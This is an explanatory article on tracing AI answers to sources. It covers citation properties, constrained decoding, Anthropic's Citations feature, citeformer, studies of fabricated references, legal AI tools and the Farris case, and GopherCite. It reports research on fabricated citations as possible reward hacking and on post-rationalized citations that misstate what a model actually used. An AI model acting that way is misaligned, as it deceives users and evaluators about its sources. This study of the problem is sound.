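# Building source tracing into AI systems: what can be guaranteed about where an answer came from

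## What it means to trace an answer to its source

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Systems built on such models now answer questions about case law, drug doses and company accounts, and many of them attach citations to their answers. Provenance is the record of which sources an answer, or part of one, came from and how. In most systems the model writes that record too, and it can write a false citation as fluently as a true one. In some systems, ordinary code produces part of the record by copying the quotation, checking the figure or logging the database query, which rules out a certain kind of error whatever the model does. How much engineers can guarantee with such code, and how much they have to rely on training the model to cite well and then testing it, depends on the part of the record.

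Several groups want a record of where an AI answer came from, for different reasons. Jack Hardinges and Irina Bejan describe them in *Attribution in the Age of AI*, a July 2026 article for Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the copyright licences of the same name. Writers and publishers want credit, and the visitors and income that a link can bring. After the fabrications of early chatbots, users expect a source they can open. Buyers in law, medicine and finance increasingly require an auditable trail to meet their own compliance rules. Regulators have begun to ask for attribution too. In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority required Google to take steps to attribute its search content clearly and accurately. Yet in a study the article cites, led by the AI Disclosures Project, more than 30% of responses from leading search-enabled models carried no attribution.

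### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, write the probability of a text of T tokens as the product of these steps:

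$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T; \theta) = P(y_1; \theta) \cdot P(y_2 \mid y_1; \theta) \cdots P(y_T \mid y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}; \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them. No term in the formula represents a source. The model generates a citation marker as it does any other text, by producing one or more tokens because they were probable at that point.

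Parametric memory is what a model can state from its weights alone. Most models will complete "The capital of Hungary is" with "Budapest" without looking anything up. The training data shaped those weights, but *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, notes that weights do not link back to the training data by default. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) adds that the same information often appears in many places in the training data, and it is hard to say which copy influenced a given output. Better record-keeping would not remove this difficulty.

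The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which adds relevant passages to the prompt before the model answers. Typically, a second, smaller model turns the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, and the software picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The documents or records that a system supplies for one answer are that answer's source set. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark built on documents that change over time, writes an answer from the model's memory as f(q), where q is the question, and an answer with retrieval as f(q, C), where C is the retrieved set. Retrieval does not produce citations by itself. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, that designers have to extend standard RAG with some mechanism for explicit references. Retrieval does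 provide a reliable list of what the model received, but not of what it used.

The difference matters because the model uses C alongside its weights, not instead of them. The same θ computes every probability, with or without passages in the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested what models do when the prompt contradicts what they memorized. They gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. Across six kinds of fact, the models gave the memorized answer about 24% of the time on average, ranging from 7% for company founders (which the smaller models mostly did not know) to 58% for official languages. Larger models fell back on memory more often. Rewording the question could change the rate by up to 95 percentage points in a single model, so whether a model follows its document can depend heavily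 on how the question is asked. The largest model in the study has 32 billion parameters, which is small compared with commercial systems, so the percentages should not be applied to those systems. If the trend with size continues, they would fall back on memory more often than the models tested.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, offer a formula for this behaviour, fitted to more than ten million trials on twelve models. Let q(y) be the probability the model gave to answer y before it saw any evidence. After evidence e, which proposes one particular answer, the probability becomes

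$$p(y \mid e) \propto q(y)^{1+a} \exp \phi_e(y)$$

where φ is the push from the evidence, zero for every answer except the proposed one, and 1 + a is the share of the prior belief that survives. A reader who updated by Bayes' rule would keep all of it, a value of one. On arithmetic problems the models kept between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model starts with probability 0.90 on one date and 0.02 on another, odds of 45 to 1, and a document states the second date. With 1 + a at 0.5, the odds shrink to the square root of 45, about 6.7 to 1, and the document prevails only if its push is stronger than that. And where the document agrees with memory, it merely adds weight to an answer that was already in front.

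### Five properties that come apart

Take an invented case. A user asks when the Suez Canal opened and how long the digging took. The system supplies two short passages.

> Passage A: "The Suez Canal opened to shipping in November 1869."
>
> Passage B: "Workers began digging in April 1859 and needed ten years."

A good answer would give November 1869, citing A, and then ten years, citing B. People would call such an answer "sourced", a word that covers five separate properties.

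Pointer validity means that the citation names an item in the source set. An answer that cites passage C fails if the set has no passage C, and a program can check this by looking for C in a list of the set's items.

Verbatim fidelity means that the text shown as a quotation matches the source character for character, which a string comparison can verify. If the answer quotes A as "opened to ships in November 1869", it misquotes A even though the pointer is correct.

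Support means that the cited passage, read by itself, backs the claim it is attached to. An answer might give the opening date, cite B, and quote "Workers began digging in April 1859" exactly. It would pass both mechanical tests, even though B does not mention the opening. A lenient reader might add ten years to 1859 and accept the citation, so checking support requires judgement and cannot be done by string comparison.

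Source use means that the cited passage causally affected what the model wrote; the literature calls this citation faithfulness. Suppose the model answers that the Suez Canal opened in November 1869, cites passage A, and quotes A's sentence accurately. Pointer validity, verbatim fidelity and support all hold. But the date is in many books, and this model would have written it without any passages. It produced the date from its weights and then attached a matching quotation from A. Producing an answer first and then citing a passage that fits it but was not used is called post-rationalization. Readers can't detect this from the answer alone. An experimenter would have to intervene, for instance by changing the date in passage A to 1871 and asking again to see whether the model's answer changes.

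Answering from memory is a problem even when the date is right and the passage confirms it, because the source set may later contain a corrected figure. The model will then print the old figure next to a link to the new document.

Finally, coverage is the share of an answer's claims that have provenance. If the answer also states, without a citation, that the canal has no locks, then two of its three claims have a source. A system that cites only the claims that are easy to source can look excellent on the other four properties.

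None of the five makes the source true. If passage A had contained the misprint 1896, a model that faithfully read, quoted and cited it would have passed every test and misinformed the user, while a model that ignored it would have been right. According to Guan (2026) in *Attributable by Construction*, attribution guarantees only that the supplied sources support the answer, and those sources may be unreliable. Adding citations does not necessarily help. *LaunderBench* (2026), a test of how research agents handle chains of citation, describes five pages that all rely on one unsupported report and so "add visibility, not warrant". *GenProve* (2026) warns that an answer with correct provenance can still omit counter-evidence from the same documents.

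### Enforced, learned, or inferred afterwards

A structural guarantee is a property that holds for every output because code outside the model's learned behaviour enforces it. Guan's CAMS, a system that summarizes several news articles at once, guarantees that every summary sentence leads to a real stretch of source text, even if every model in the pipeline performs badly. A language model first splits each article into short claims and copies out a quotation for each claim. Code then searches the article for each quotation by ordinary string matching, accepting near matches above a threshold, and discards any claim whose quotation it cannot find. The system groups equivalent claims from different articles under one identifier and stores the locations of their quotations in a table. A model writes the summary from the selected claims and must end every sentence with identifiers, and code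 drops any sentence whose identifiers do not parse. The whole process costs about eight times as much as one ordinary model call, but human checkers needed 9 seconds per claim, compared with 31 with a conventional citing system.

Trained-in behaviour is a property that a model often shows because developers trained or prompted it to, but that no mechanism enforces. *RSAT* (2026) trains small models to answer questions about tables and cite the cells they rely on. The training reward adds up several terms: the correctness of the answer, the fraction of cited cells that lie inside the table (weight 0.3), an automatic estimate of whether the cited cells support each step (weight 0.5), and a term that discourages citing everything. The second term rewards pointer validity, which a few lines of code could have enforced instead.

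Rewards of this kind also depend on someone checking the citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) hypothesizes that training itself encourages fabrication, because a made-up citation looks as good as a real one to an evaluator who doesn't look it up, and checking is too expensive for most training pipelines. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) found that rewarding correct answers produced no measurable change in citation faithfulness.

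The remaining option is to infer the source after the text is written. Some methods search for a passage that fits each finished sentence. Others, described in *C²-Cite* (2026), analyse the model's internal signals, such as its attention patterns, to estimate where a statement came from. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods with markers that developers embed beforehand. Inference works on existing models without changes but yields only probabilities, while embedded markers give explicit attribution but require changes to the data or the training. Searching for a fitting passage can show only that a source corroborates a sentence. Creative Commons distinguishes this from the harder question of whether removing the source would have changed the output.

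Comparisons of citing during and after writing have not produced a clear winner. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods of each kind on four datasets, nearly all with the same 8-billion-parameter model. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims to verify, citing while writing reached 94% correctness but found only 27% of the reference citations, while citing afterwards reached 75% correctness and found 74% of them. On ALCE, a question-answering benchmark, the advanced method that cited afterwards scored higher on both measures. Across all datasets, human annotators found at least one citation that was fabricated or pointed outside the reference collection in 41% of the answers cited during writing and 37% of those cited afterwards. The timing made little difference to this error, which restricting citations to listed sources would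 prevent.

Guan ran a better-controlled version of the comparison, keeping the claims and the writer the same and moving only the assignment of citations to the end. Citation precision fell from 84 to 79, and 11% of the sentences now had no citation. This suggests that enforcement had mainly increased coverage and had improved accuracy only a little.

### Constrained decoding

CAMS checks identifiers after the model has written them. Software can also intervene earlier, at the moment when it picks the next token. Constrained decoding means setting the probability of forbidden next tokens to zero while the model writes. The software then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again. If Ω is the set of allowed tokens,

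$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{w \in \Omega} p(w)} \quad \text{for } v \in \Omega, \qquad q(v) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose a model's vocabulary has five tokens. The model has written that the canal opened in November 1869 and has just started a citation, so the next token should be a passage label. The only passages are A and B.

| Token | Probability before masking | Probability after masking |
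|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.40 | 0 |
| the | 0.15 | 0 |
| full stop | 0.05 | 0 |

The allowed tokens had a total probability of 0.40, and dividing each token's probability by 0.40 gives the last column. Before masking, the most likely continuation was a citation to a passage that does not exist. The mask makes that citation impossible, however poor the model is. Random sampling will still pick B one time in four, though, and B contains nothing about the opening. The mask guarantees pointer validity, but whether the cited passage supports the answer still depends on the model.

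The method extends from single labels to whole grammars. Alpay and Senturk prove that every output that reaches its end is legal, because the mask allows only tokens that leave some legal completion possible, and allows the end-of-text token only when the text so far is legal. An output cut off by a length limit may not be legal.

Masking changes the probabilities the model assigns to its next token. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures this change as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a single step, the divergence is the logarithm of one over the allowed tokens' share of the probability. It is 0.92 in the example above, and would be 4.6 if the allowed tokens had held only 1% of the probability. The divergences add up over successive steps, and each forced token becomes part of the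 text on which the model bases the next one.

A subtler distortion is that a masked model produces legal texts in different proportions from a free model whose illegal outputs are discarded. This happens because the mask checks whether a legal ending exists but ignores how unlikely the model was to reach it. Alpay and Senturk construct a case with two legal texts, "a" and "ba". The free model begins with "b" 40% of the time but then almost never continues with "a", so "ba" makes up only about 6% of its legal outputs. The mask allows "b" as a start and then forces "a", so "ba" appears 40% of the time.

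Neither effect shows that constraints make answers worse in practice. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that, with the model's reasoning held fixed, constraining only the final answer generally improves it, because probability moves from invalid answers to valid ones. A citation label is short, and the model was probably about to write one anyway, so forcing a label should interfere little with the output. Forcing a long exact quotation interferes more.

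### The case for binding and the case for testing

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) makes the most principled argument for building provenance into AI systems. Its principle of provenance binding is "Every output assertion must be structurally bound to a verifiable source." Here, "structurally bound" means linked through structured metadata that software can check independently. A note in the text is not enough, because a model can learn to write any note.

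Suppose a supervisor sees only the model's text and can do only a limited amount of checking. A user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The study may exist, or it may not, in which case the honest response is to decline. If checking a plausible answer takes more work than the supervisor can do, the supervisor can't tell the two cases apart and gives the answer the same reward in both. Training then pushes the model in the same direction either way, so the model can't learn to answer when the study exists and decline when it doesn't. Adding more judges who read only the same text provides no new information.

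Their experiments on four small models give a reason to treat citations separately. High internal uncertainty was generally a fairly good warning of fabrication, but the models were less uncertain about invented references than real ones. Looking up whether the cited source exists compensated for this. With checks on 30% of outputs, adding the lookup raised accuracy from 90.2% to 91.8%. The gain was small partly because few of the test questions involved citations.

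The proof depends on the premise that checking takes too long to be practical. Mason and Anand exclude the annotation of training data, where people can spend as long as they like on each example. They also acknowledge that a system could return false provenance, and they tested binding only through that one lookup. Their results therefore support enforcing pointer validity but provide little evidence about the other properties.

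The opposing argument is that such enforcement cannot guarantee the properties readers care about most, and Guan's own figures are good evidence for it. CAMS is built so that every sentence links to a real piece of source text, but human annotators judged only 89% of its claims fully supported. About one in nine claims therefore had a working link to text that did not fully support it. According to Guan, this happens when the extracting model misreads a passage or replaces a pronoun with the wrong name, or when the system merges two claims that differ slightly. CAMS checks for support automatically, but the check is another learned model and also makes mistakes.

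Source use is harder still, because it concerns the computation inside the network. A rule can require the model to verify each source before relying on it, but the model's answer may not follow the result of that check. Kawada and Kellis found that models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked only to check it went on to adopt that answer 93 to 100% of the time on a set of logic problems. Whether a model uses the result of its check depends on what it has learned, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

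In both cases, readers may not act on what a trace shows them. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) gave 26 researchers an interface that matched each claim in a model's answer to evidence in the source papers and flagged claims that had none. The researchers trusted the model less than they did with ordinary citations but relied on its text about as much. They were working under time pressure and with a more cluttered screen.

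## Claude's Citations feature and legal research tools: links to real documents

Pointer validity is the easiest of the five properties to enforce, and several companies sell products that enforce it. Anthropic, which develops Claude, added such a feature to its API (the interface other companies' software uses to call a model) in January 2025. Legal publishers had been selling research tools with linked citations since late 2023, and researchers have tested some of those tools and shown how much a working link does not guarantee.

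### How the Citations feature works

A developer sends Claude one or more documents with a question and turns on citations. According to Anthropic's documentation for the feature, *Citations*, software first splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. A sentence is the smallest unit Claude can cite, but Claude can also cite several consecutive sentences as one passage. Developers who want other units, such as the entries in a transcript, can supply their own blocks, which the software does not split.

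The model then writes its answer and marks its citations in a fixed internal format. Software converts each mark into a location in the document and copies the text found there. The developer receives a series of text blocks, some with citations attached. In the documentation's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The block "the grass is green" comes with a document number, the character range 0 to 20, and the sentence found there. The model does not generate the quoted sentence, and Anthropic does not charge for it as output.

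The May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Citations* says that citations "are guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents", and attributes this to the parsing and copying. Because software copies the cited passage, the passage is also verbatim, with two limits. First, it matches the text that the software extracted, which may differ from the printed page. For example, a PDF passage in Anthropic's *Citations* (2024), a page of worked examples since updated for newer models, has a stray control character in place of the hyphen in "self-improvement". Second, any words the model puts in quotation marks in its own prose are ordinary generated text, and the documented process has no step that compares them with the source.

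Anthropic does not document what happens if the model tries to cite a location that does not exist. The software might prevent the model from writing such a citation, or discard it afterwards. Both methods would preserve the guarantee that citations point to real locations, but discarding a citation would leave its claim without one.

How much of an answer is cited depends on the model, because it chooses which claims to cite. In one of the worked examples, a customer of a fictional pet shop has just placed an order and asks where the tracking number is. The answer cites two sentences from a help article about when tracking numbers go out, then adds, without a citation, that the order probably hasn't shipped yet. The uncited sentence is a reasonable inference, and it answers the question most directly.

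Anthropic's documentation acknowledges this gap in its advice on extracting data. To get a citation for each extracted value, Anthropic recommends asking for one line per field, splitting the lines with ordinary code, and then checking that each field has a value and at least one citation, since "The API doesn't guarantee either." A prompt that demands only JSON, a standard data format, may produce few citations or none. As of May 2026, developers could not close the gap by imposing a format either, because the API rejected any request that combined citations with Structured Outputs, the feature that forces an answer into a fixed schema. Their own code can still reject any field that has no citation, which guarantees that no unsourced value gets through but leaves some values missing.

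A smaller gap in the input is that each document can have a title and a context note, which the model reads but cannot cite. A claim that comes from the note will have either no citation or a citation to some other text.

Whether a cited passage supports the claim also depends on the model. When the feature launched, the software developer Simon Willison gave Claude one of his own articles and asked for the top trends (*Anthropic's new Citations API*, 2025). Claude answered that 18 organizations had models ranking above the original GPT-4, and the attached passage contained that number. But the parser would also have attached an irrelevant sentence if Claude had cited one.

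The performance figures in the launch announcement come from Anthropic and its customers. Anthropic (2025) reports that the feature raised recall by up to 15% over most custom-built citation systems. Endex, a firm that builds AI agents for finance, reports that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0% and that references per response rose by 20%. Enforcement should produce a fall to zero. The gains in recall and references depend on how well Claude has learned to cite, and could change with the next model. None of these figures measures how often the cited passage supports the claim.

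### Enforcement at the sampler, the schema and the provider

The open-source library citeformer, by Blaise Albis-Burdige, gives developers one interface for enforcing citations across several companies' models. For each request, it builds a small grammar that defines a citation as a bracketed number from 1 to the number of sources supplied. Where that rule takes effect depends on who runs the model.

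| Where the rule takes effect | Models | What prevents a citation to source 7 when there are six | What the developer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token sampler | Open models on the developer's own machine | citeformer masks the forbidden tokens before sampling | The whole mechanism |
| Output schema | OpenAI, Gemini and Mistral models, through their APIs | The provider enforces a schema that lists the permitted numbers | The schema, but not the provider's sampler |
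| Provider's own feature | Claude, through Citations | Anthropic's software | Only the result |

citeformer's *Guarantees* describes the schema level as a validator on the provider's server that rejects bad answers. The library's later description has providers masking tokens during writing, as they have done since late 2025. Either way, the application receives only valid source numbers. The difference matters to someone who has to explain to an auditor which component enforces the rule. With a local model, that person can point to code. With Claude, citeformer converts Anthropic's output to its own format and adds no enforcement, so the evidence is Anthropic's promise plus whatever tests the developer runs.

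Albis-Burdige tested the mask by explicitly instructing the model to cite sources 7 and 8 when only six existed. Without the mask, the model complied every time. With it, there were no invented citations, either in this test or in 40 further runs across four kinds of prompt, two models and five random seeds. These are the developer's own results. The grammar prevents invented source numbers unless the code has a bug, so the test is best read as a check of the implementation. The 100% rate without the mask does not show how often models invent source numbers in normal use, because the prompt was designed to cause the error.

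The test does not show what the masked model cites instead. If it has been told to cite source 7 but can write only 1 to 6, it may pick one of those. A reader would notice a citation to a missing source at once, but would have to open the cited source to discover that it is irrelevant. citeformer's strictest setting makes irrelevant citations more likely because it requires a citation at the end of every sentence. According to citeformer's documentation, if the search step returned irrelevant passages, "the model has to cite them anyway". The library's optional check of whether a source supports the sentence citing it is a second learned model, as in CAMS.

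The strict setting had another problem with small models. The first version of the grammar set no limit on the length of a sentence before its citation. citeformer's *ADR-007*, a design note, records that a model could continue the same sentence until it reached its output limit, without ever citing anything. The grammar allowed every token, and the guarantee against invented citations still held. The developer at first recommended larger models. citeformer's *ADR-009* (2026) then changed the rule so that after 240 characters, the mask allows only the start of a citation. Longer sentences therefore break off in the middle of a clause, with the citation at the break. About 95% of the sentences in the developer's benchmark had fewer than roughly 180 characters, so most text should be unaffected, and users can raise the limit. Taken literally, the published rule also forbids full stops inside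 a sentence, which would exclude decimals and the "v." in the names of court cases.

### When there is no list of sources

All these methods need a list of permitted sources. A chatbot asked for references without supplied documents or search has no such list, so it writes titles and authors from parametric memory. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) measured how often those references exist. They gave four models 144 questions from six academic fields and asked for a paragraph with a reference list. The basic prompt asked for five references. A second version limited publication dates to a range, typically the last five years. A third asked for a survey of the literature with eight references, a fourth told the model not to claim access to memorized training documents, and a fifth combined all three demands. The 2,880 runs produced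 17,443 citations.

Software then looked for each reference in two scholarly databases, Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and scored the best match:

$$s = 0.60\,t + 0.20\,a + 0.15\,y + 0.05\,v$$

Here t is the similarity of the titles, a the overlap in authors' surnames, y the agreement of the years and v the similarity of the venues, each between 0 and 1. The software classed a reference as an existing work if it scored at least 0.85, as a fabrication if it scored below 0.60, and as unresolved otherwise. For example, a reference with a nearly correct title (0.9), half the right authors, the right year and a roughly similar journal name (0.6) scores 0.82 and is unresolved. The table gives the share of references that the software confirmed as existing.

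| Model | Basic | Restricted years | Survey | No claim of access | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 34.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 0.5% |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 0.1% |

The restriction on years is the most informative condition. At most 2.6% of the models' references fell outside the range, but the share that existed dropped sharply. A model can easily give an invented reference a date in the range, so a program that checked only dates would have passed nearly all of these references.

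Between 36% and 61% of references were unresolved, so the true shares of existing and fabricated references are both probably a little higher than the table suggests. When the researchers checked 35 of the unresolved references by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 existed, and 15 remained unclear. If the same proportions held for all the unresolved references, no more than 52% of references would exist for any model under any prompt. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and none could search, so the percentages do not describe current assistants with web access. The study also did not check whether the references that existed supported the text.

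The comparison with citeformer is therefore only partly fair. Zhao and colleagues asked for works that could come from anywhere in the literature, while citeformer chooses from a handful of supplied ones. Much of the protection comes from supplying the list, and the mask removes the remaining chance of citing a work outside it.

### What the legal publishers promised

Legal research seems well suited to this kind of protection because the publishers own large databases of court decisions, every decision has a standard citation, and software can check whether a citation exists. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate the American market, and both added AI assistants with retrieval in late 2023 and early 2024.

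LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", as LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) recounts. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, said its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". The companies sometimes used "hallucination" to mean an invented case and sometimes to mean any plausible falsehood.

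Researchers from Stanford and Yale tested these promises in *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025). They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before running most of the tests, so that they could not choose questions after seeing the answers. Of the questions, 80 were general research questions (some from bar exam practice), 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. Between March and May 2024, the team put the questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, to two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and to GPT-4 without retrieval.

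Legal experts on the team scored each answer by hand as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They then scored each correct answer as grounded if its citations supported its main claims, misgrounded if it cited a source that did not support them, or ungrounded if it had no citation for them. The researchers counted incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinated, and refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete. A fourth scorer, who saw only the written instructions, reassessed 48 answers and agreed with the original verdict on 85% of them.

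Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate, 18% incomplete and 17% hallucinated. Westlaw's tool was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated 33% of the time. Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on articles by the company's own lawyers, gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions and hallucinated on just over one in six. GPT-4 hallucinated 43% of the time, according to the study's chart, reproduced in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval clearly helped, but a product can also lower its hallucination rate by answering less often. Excluding incomplete answers, hallucinations made up about a fifth of answers from Lexis+ AI, 44% from Westlaw and nearly half from Ask Practical Law AI.

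Part of Westlaw's high hallucination rate comes from the length of its answers. They averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement made the whole answer count as hallucinated.

### Why the linked answers were wrong

All three legal products listed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could compare each wrong answer with its sources and assign one or more likely causes. The table shows how often each cause appeared among each product's hallucinated answers.

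| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Model agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term that sounds similar. It also answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines by citing a case on tax court deadlines. Better search could prevent errors like these. Westlaw's tool more often had a useful document but misread it. In one answer, it had the relevant passage and linked to the right page, but reported that a court had recognized players' rights to digital property in the game Second Life. The passage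 only described an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant.

Magesh and colleagues conclude that LexisNexis's slogan was true only in the narrowest sense, that the tool linked to real documents. They point out that by this standard, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also be free of hallucinations. LexisNexis came close to this reading when it released a second version in 2024 and wrote that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free".

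The study also describes a failure that safeguards on citations may cause. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from a case that a higher court had since overruled, and gave no citation for it. The researchers suspect, but could not confirm from outside, that the software added citations in a second pass and suppressed any case that Westlaw's database flagged as bad law. If so, the filter removed the link but left the claim, which made the statements most likely to be wrong the hardest to check. A safer design would remove the sentence together with its citation, as CAMS does when a sentence has no usable identifier.

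The publishers disputed the results. The researchers had at first tested only one Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI, because they had no access to Westlaw's. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that the company then gave them access, and that the new tests produced the 33% figure. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower rate, but did not publish them. A fairer objection is that the questions were deliberately hard. The researchers agree that their rates do not estimate how often lawyers meet errors in daily work. They were testing whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, and even a much lower rate would have shown that it had not.

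### Tests since 2024

LLRX notes that the study covers neither LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters launched in August 2025. The rates of 17% and 33% therefore don't describe the tools on sale in 2026.

The largest later comparison, *VLAIR* (2025) from the AI benchmarking company Vals AI, did not include the market leaders. It put 200 questions from large law firms to three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT with web search, and practising lawyers who could not use generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%. ChatGPT and the legal products both averaged 80% on accuracy, but the legal products scored six points higher on the quality of their sources.

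By mid-2025, access to a legal database was improving the citations more than the answers. In some cases ChatGPT reported that it could not find a judgment, then answered from memory and earned partial credit. Such an answer may help the user, but it can't be traced to a source. On the one question that required a survey of all 50 states, ChatGPT and the lawyers gave correct answers with weak sources, while Alexi relied on an incomplete secondary summary and Counsel Stack timed out. LexisNexis markets surveys of this kind as taking only minutes. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) argues that this claim still needs rigorous testing.

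These scores cannot be compared with the Stanford rates because Vals AI gave graded marks, combined the relevance and validity of sources into one score, and did not report how often a cited source failed to support a claim. Vals AI also let vendors withdraw before publication, and at least one participant is its customer. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were absent. Some of them had taken part in an earlier Vals AI report on other legal tasks. *From Process to Evidence*, a July 2026 review, found that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly, measure different things, and each cover particular tools at one point in time.

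Invented cases seem to come mainly from tools without a legal database. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* counts more than 400 court cases worldwide with fabricated citations or statutes, most of them from consumer chatbots. We would expect this if linked citations work, but consumer chatbots probably also have more users. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study, a public defender complains instead that the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often cite cases that "do not stand for the principles that they say the case says".

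### A real case with an invented quotation

A federal appeals court documented an error of this kind in April 2026. John Farris had appealed the longer sentence he received for a leading role in drug trafficking. His lawyer's staff uploaded the court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft of the brief, and the lawyer then worked on it for six hours. The brief stated that the same appeals court had reversed a similar penalty in *United States v. Washington*, and quoted that decision as holding that "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient".

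*Washington* is a real decision, and the reference led to the right volume of the law reports. But in *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit explained that the quotation does not appear in the decision, and that the judges could not find similar wording in any relevant authority. The court in *Washington* had also ruled the other way, upholding the penalty. The brief contained two more invented quotations attributed to real sources. The lawyer admitted that the AI had produced all three and that he had not checked them properly. The Sixth Circuit removed him from the case and denied him payment for the appeal.

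Thomson Reuters had appeared as a customer in Anthropic's announcement of Citations, where CoCounsel's head of product praised the feature for making links to primary sources easier to build. The court's opinion does not establish whether the drafting function used Citations, so the case is not a test of the feature. It does show that false quotations and false descriptions of a decision need different checks. A string comparison would have caught the false quotation in a fraction of a second, and some systems prevent such quotations while the model is writing. But if the brief had quoted a genuine sentence from *Washington* and still claimed that the decision reversed the penalty, it would have passed the comparison. To catch that error, a person or another model has to read the decision.

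Models are not yet dependable at checking citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, with the number growing each year. They then tested models on 1,300 excerpts of legal briefs into which they had inserted errors. GPT-5 did best, working as an agent that took about 15 steps per excerpt. It found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were right, was only 55.0%. Those two figures imply that about 41% of its warnings were right, so a lawyer who followed up every warning would spend most of that time on correct citations.

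## GopherCite and FullCite: forcing quotations to match the source

Software can rule out invented quotations, like those in John Farris's appeal, by controlling what the model writes inside a quotation. The idea goes back to GopherCite, which the AI laboratory DeepMind built in 2022 from Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter language model. Tests of GopherCite and its successors show that these models can still quote the wrong part of a document, even when they cannot misquote it.

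### GopherCite's quotation mode

In GopherCite, software sends the user's question to Google Search and shows the model one of the resulting pages at a time. The model then writes a single string with three parts: a claim in its own words, the page's title, and a quotation from the page. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) designed this format in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. Angle brackets enclose the claim, round brackets the title and square brackets the quotation, with percent signs between the parts, so software can always tell which part the model is writing.

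GopherCite tracks the model's place in the output with a finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and changes state when it reads a particular symbol. The machine has seven states. At the start and inside the claim, the model can write any token. After closing the claim, the model must open a title, which has to match the title of a supplied page exactly, and then open a quotation. Inside the quotation, the software masks every token that does not continue a passage in the source, so the model can only keep copying or end the quotation. After the closing bracket, the model can write freely again or start another claim.

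For example, a source might read "Suez opened in 1869 and then Corinth opened in 1893", where each of the ten words is one token. The model has generated the claim that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, and it starts its quotation with "opened".

| Quotation so far | Where it matches the source | What the mask allows next |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | anywhere | Suez, opened, in, 1869, and, then, Corinth, 1893 |
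| opened | word 2 and word 8 | in, or the end of the quotation |
| opened in | words 2–3 and words 8–9 | 1869, 1893, or the end |
| opened in 1869 | words 2–4 | and, or the end |

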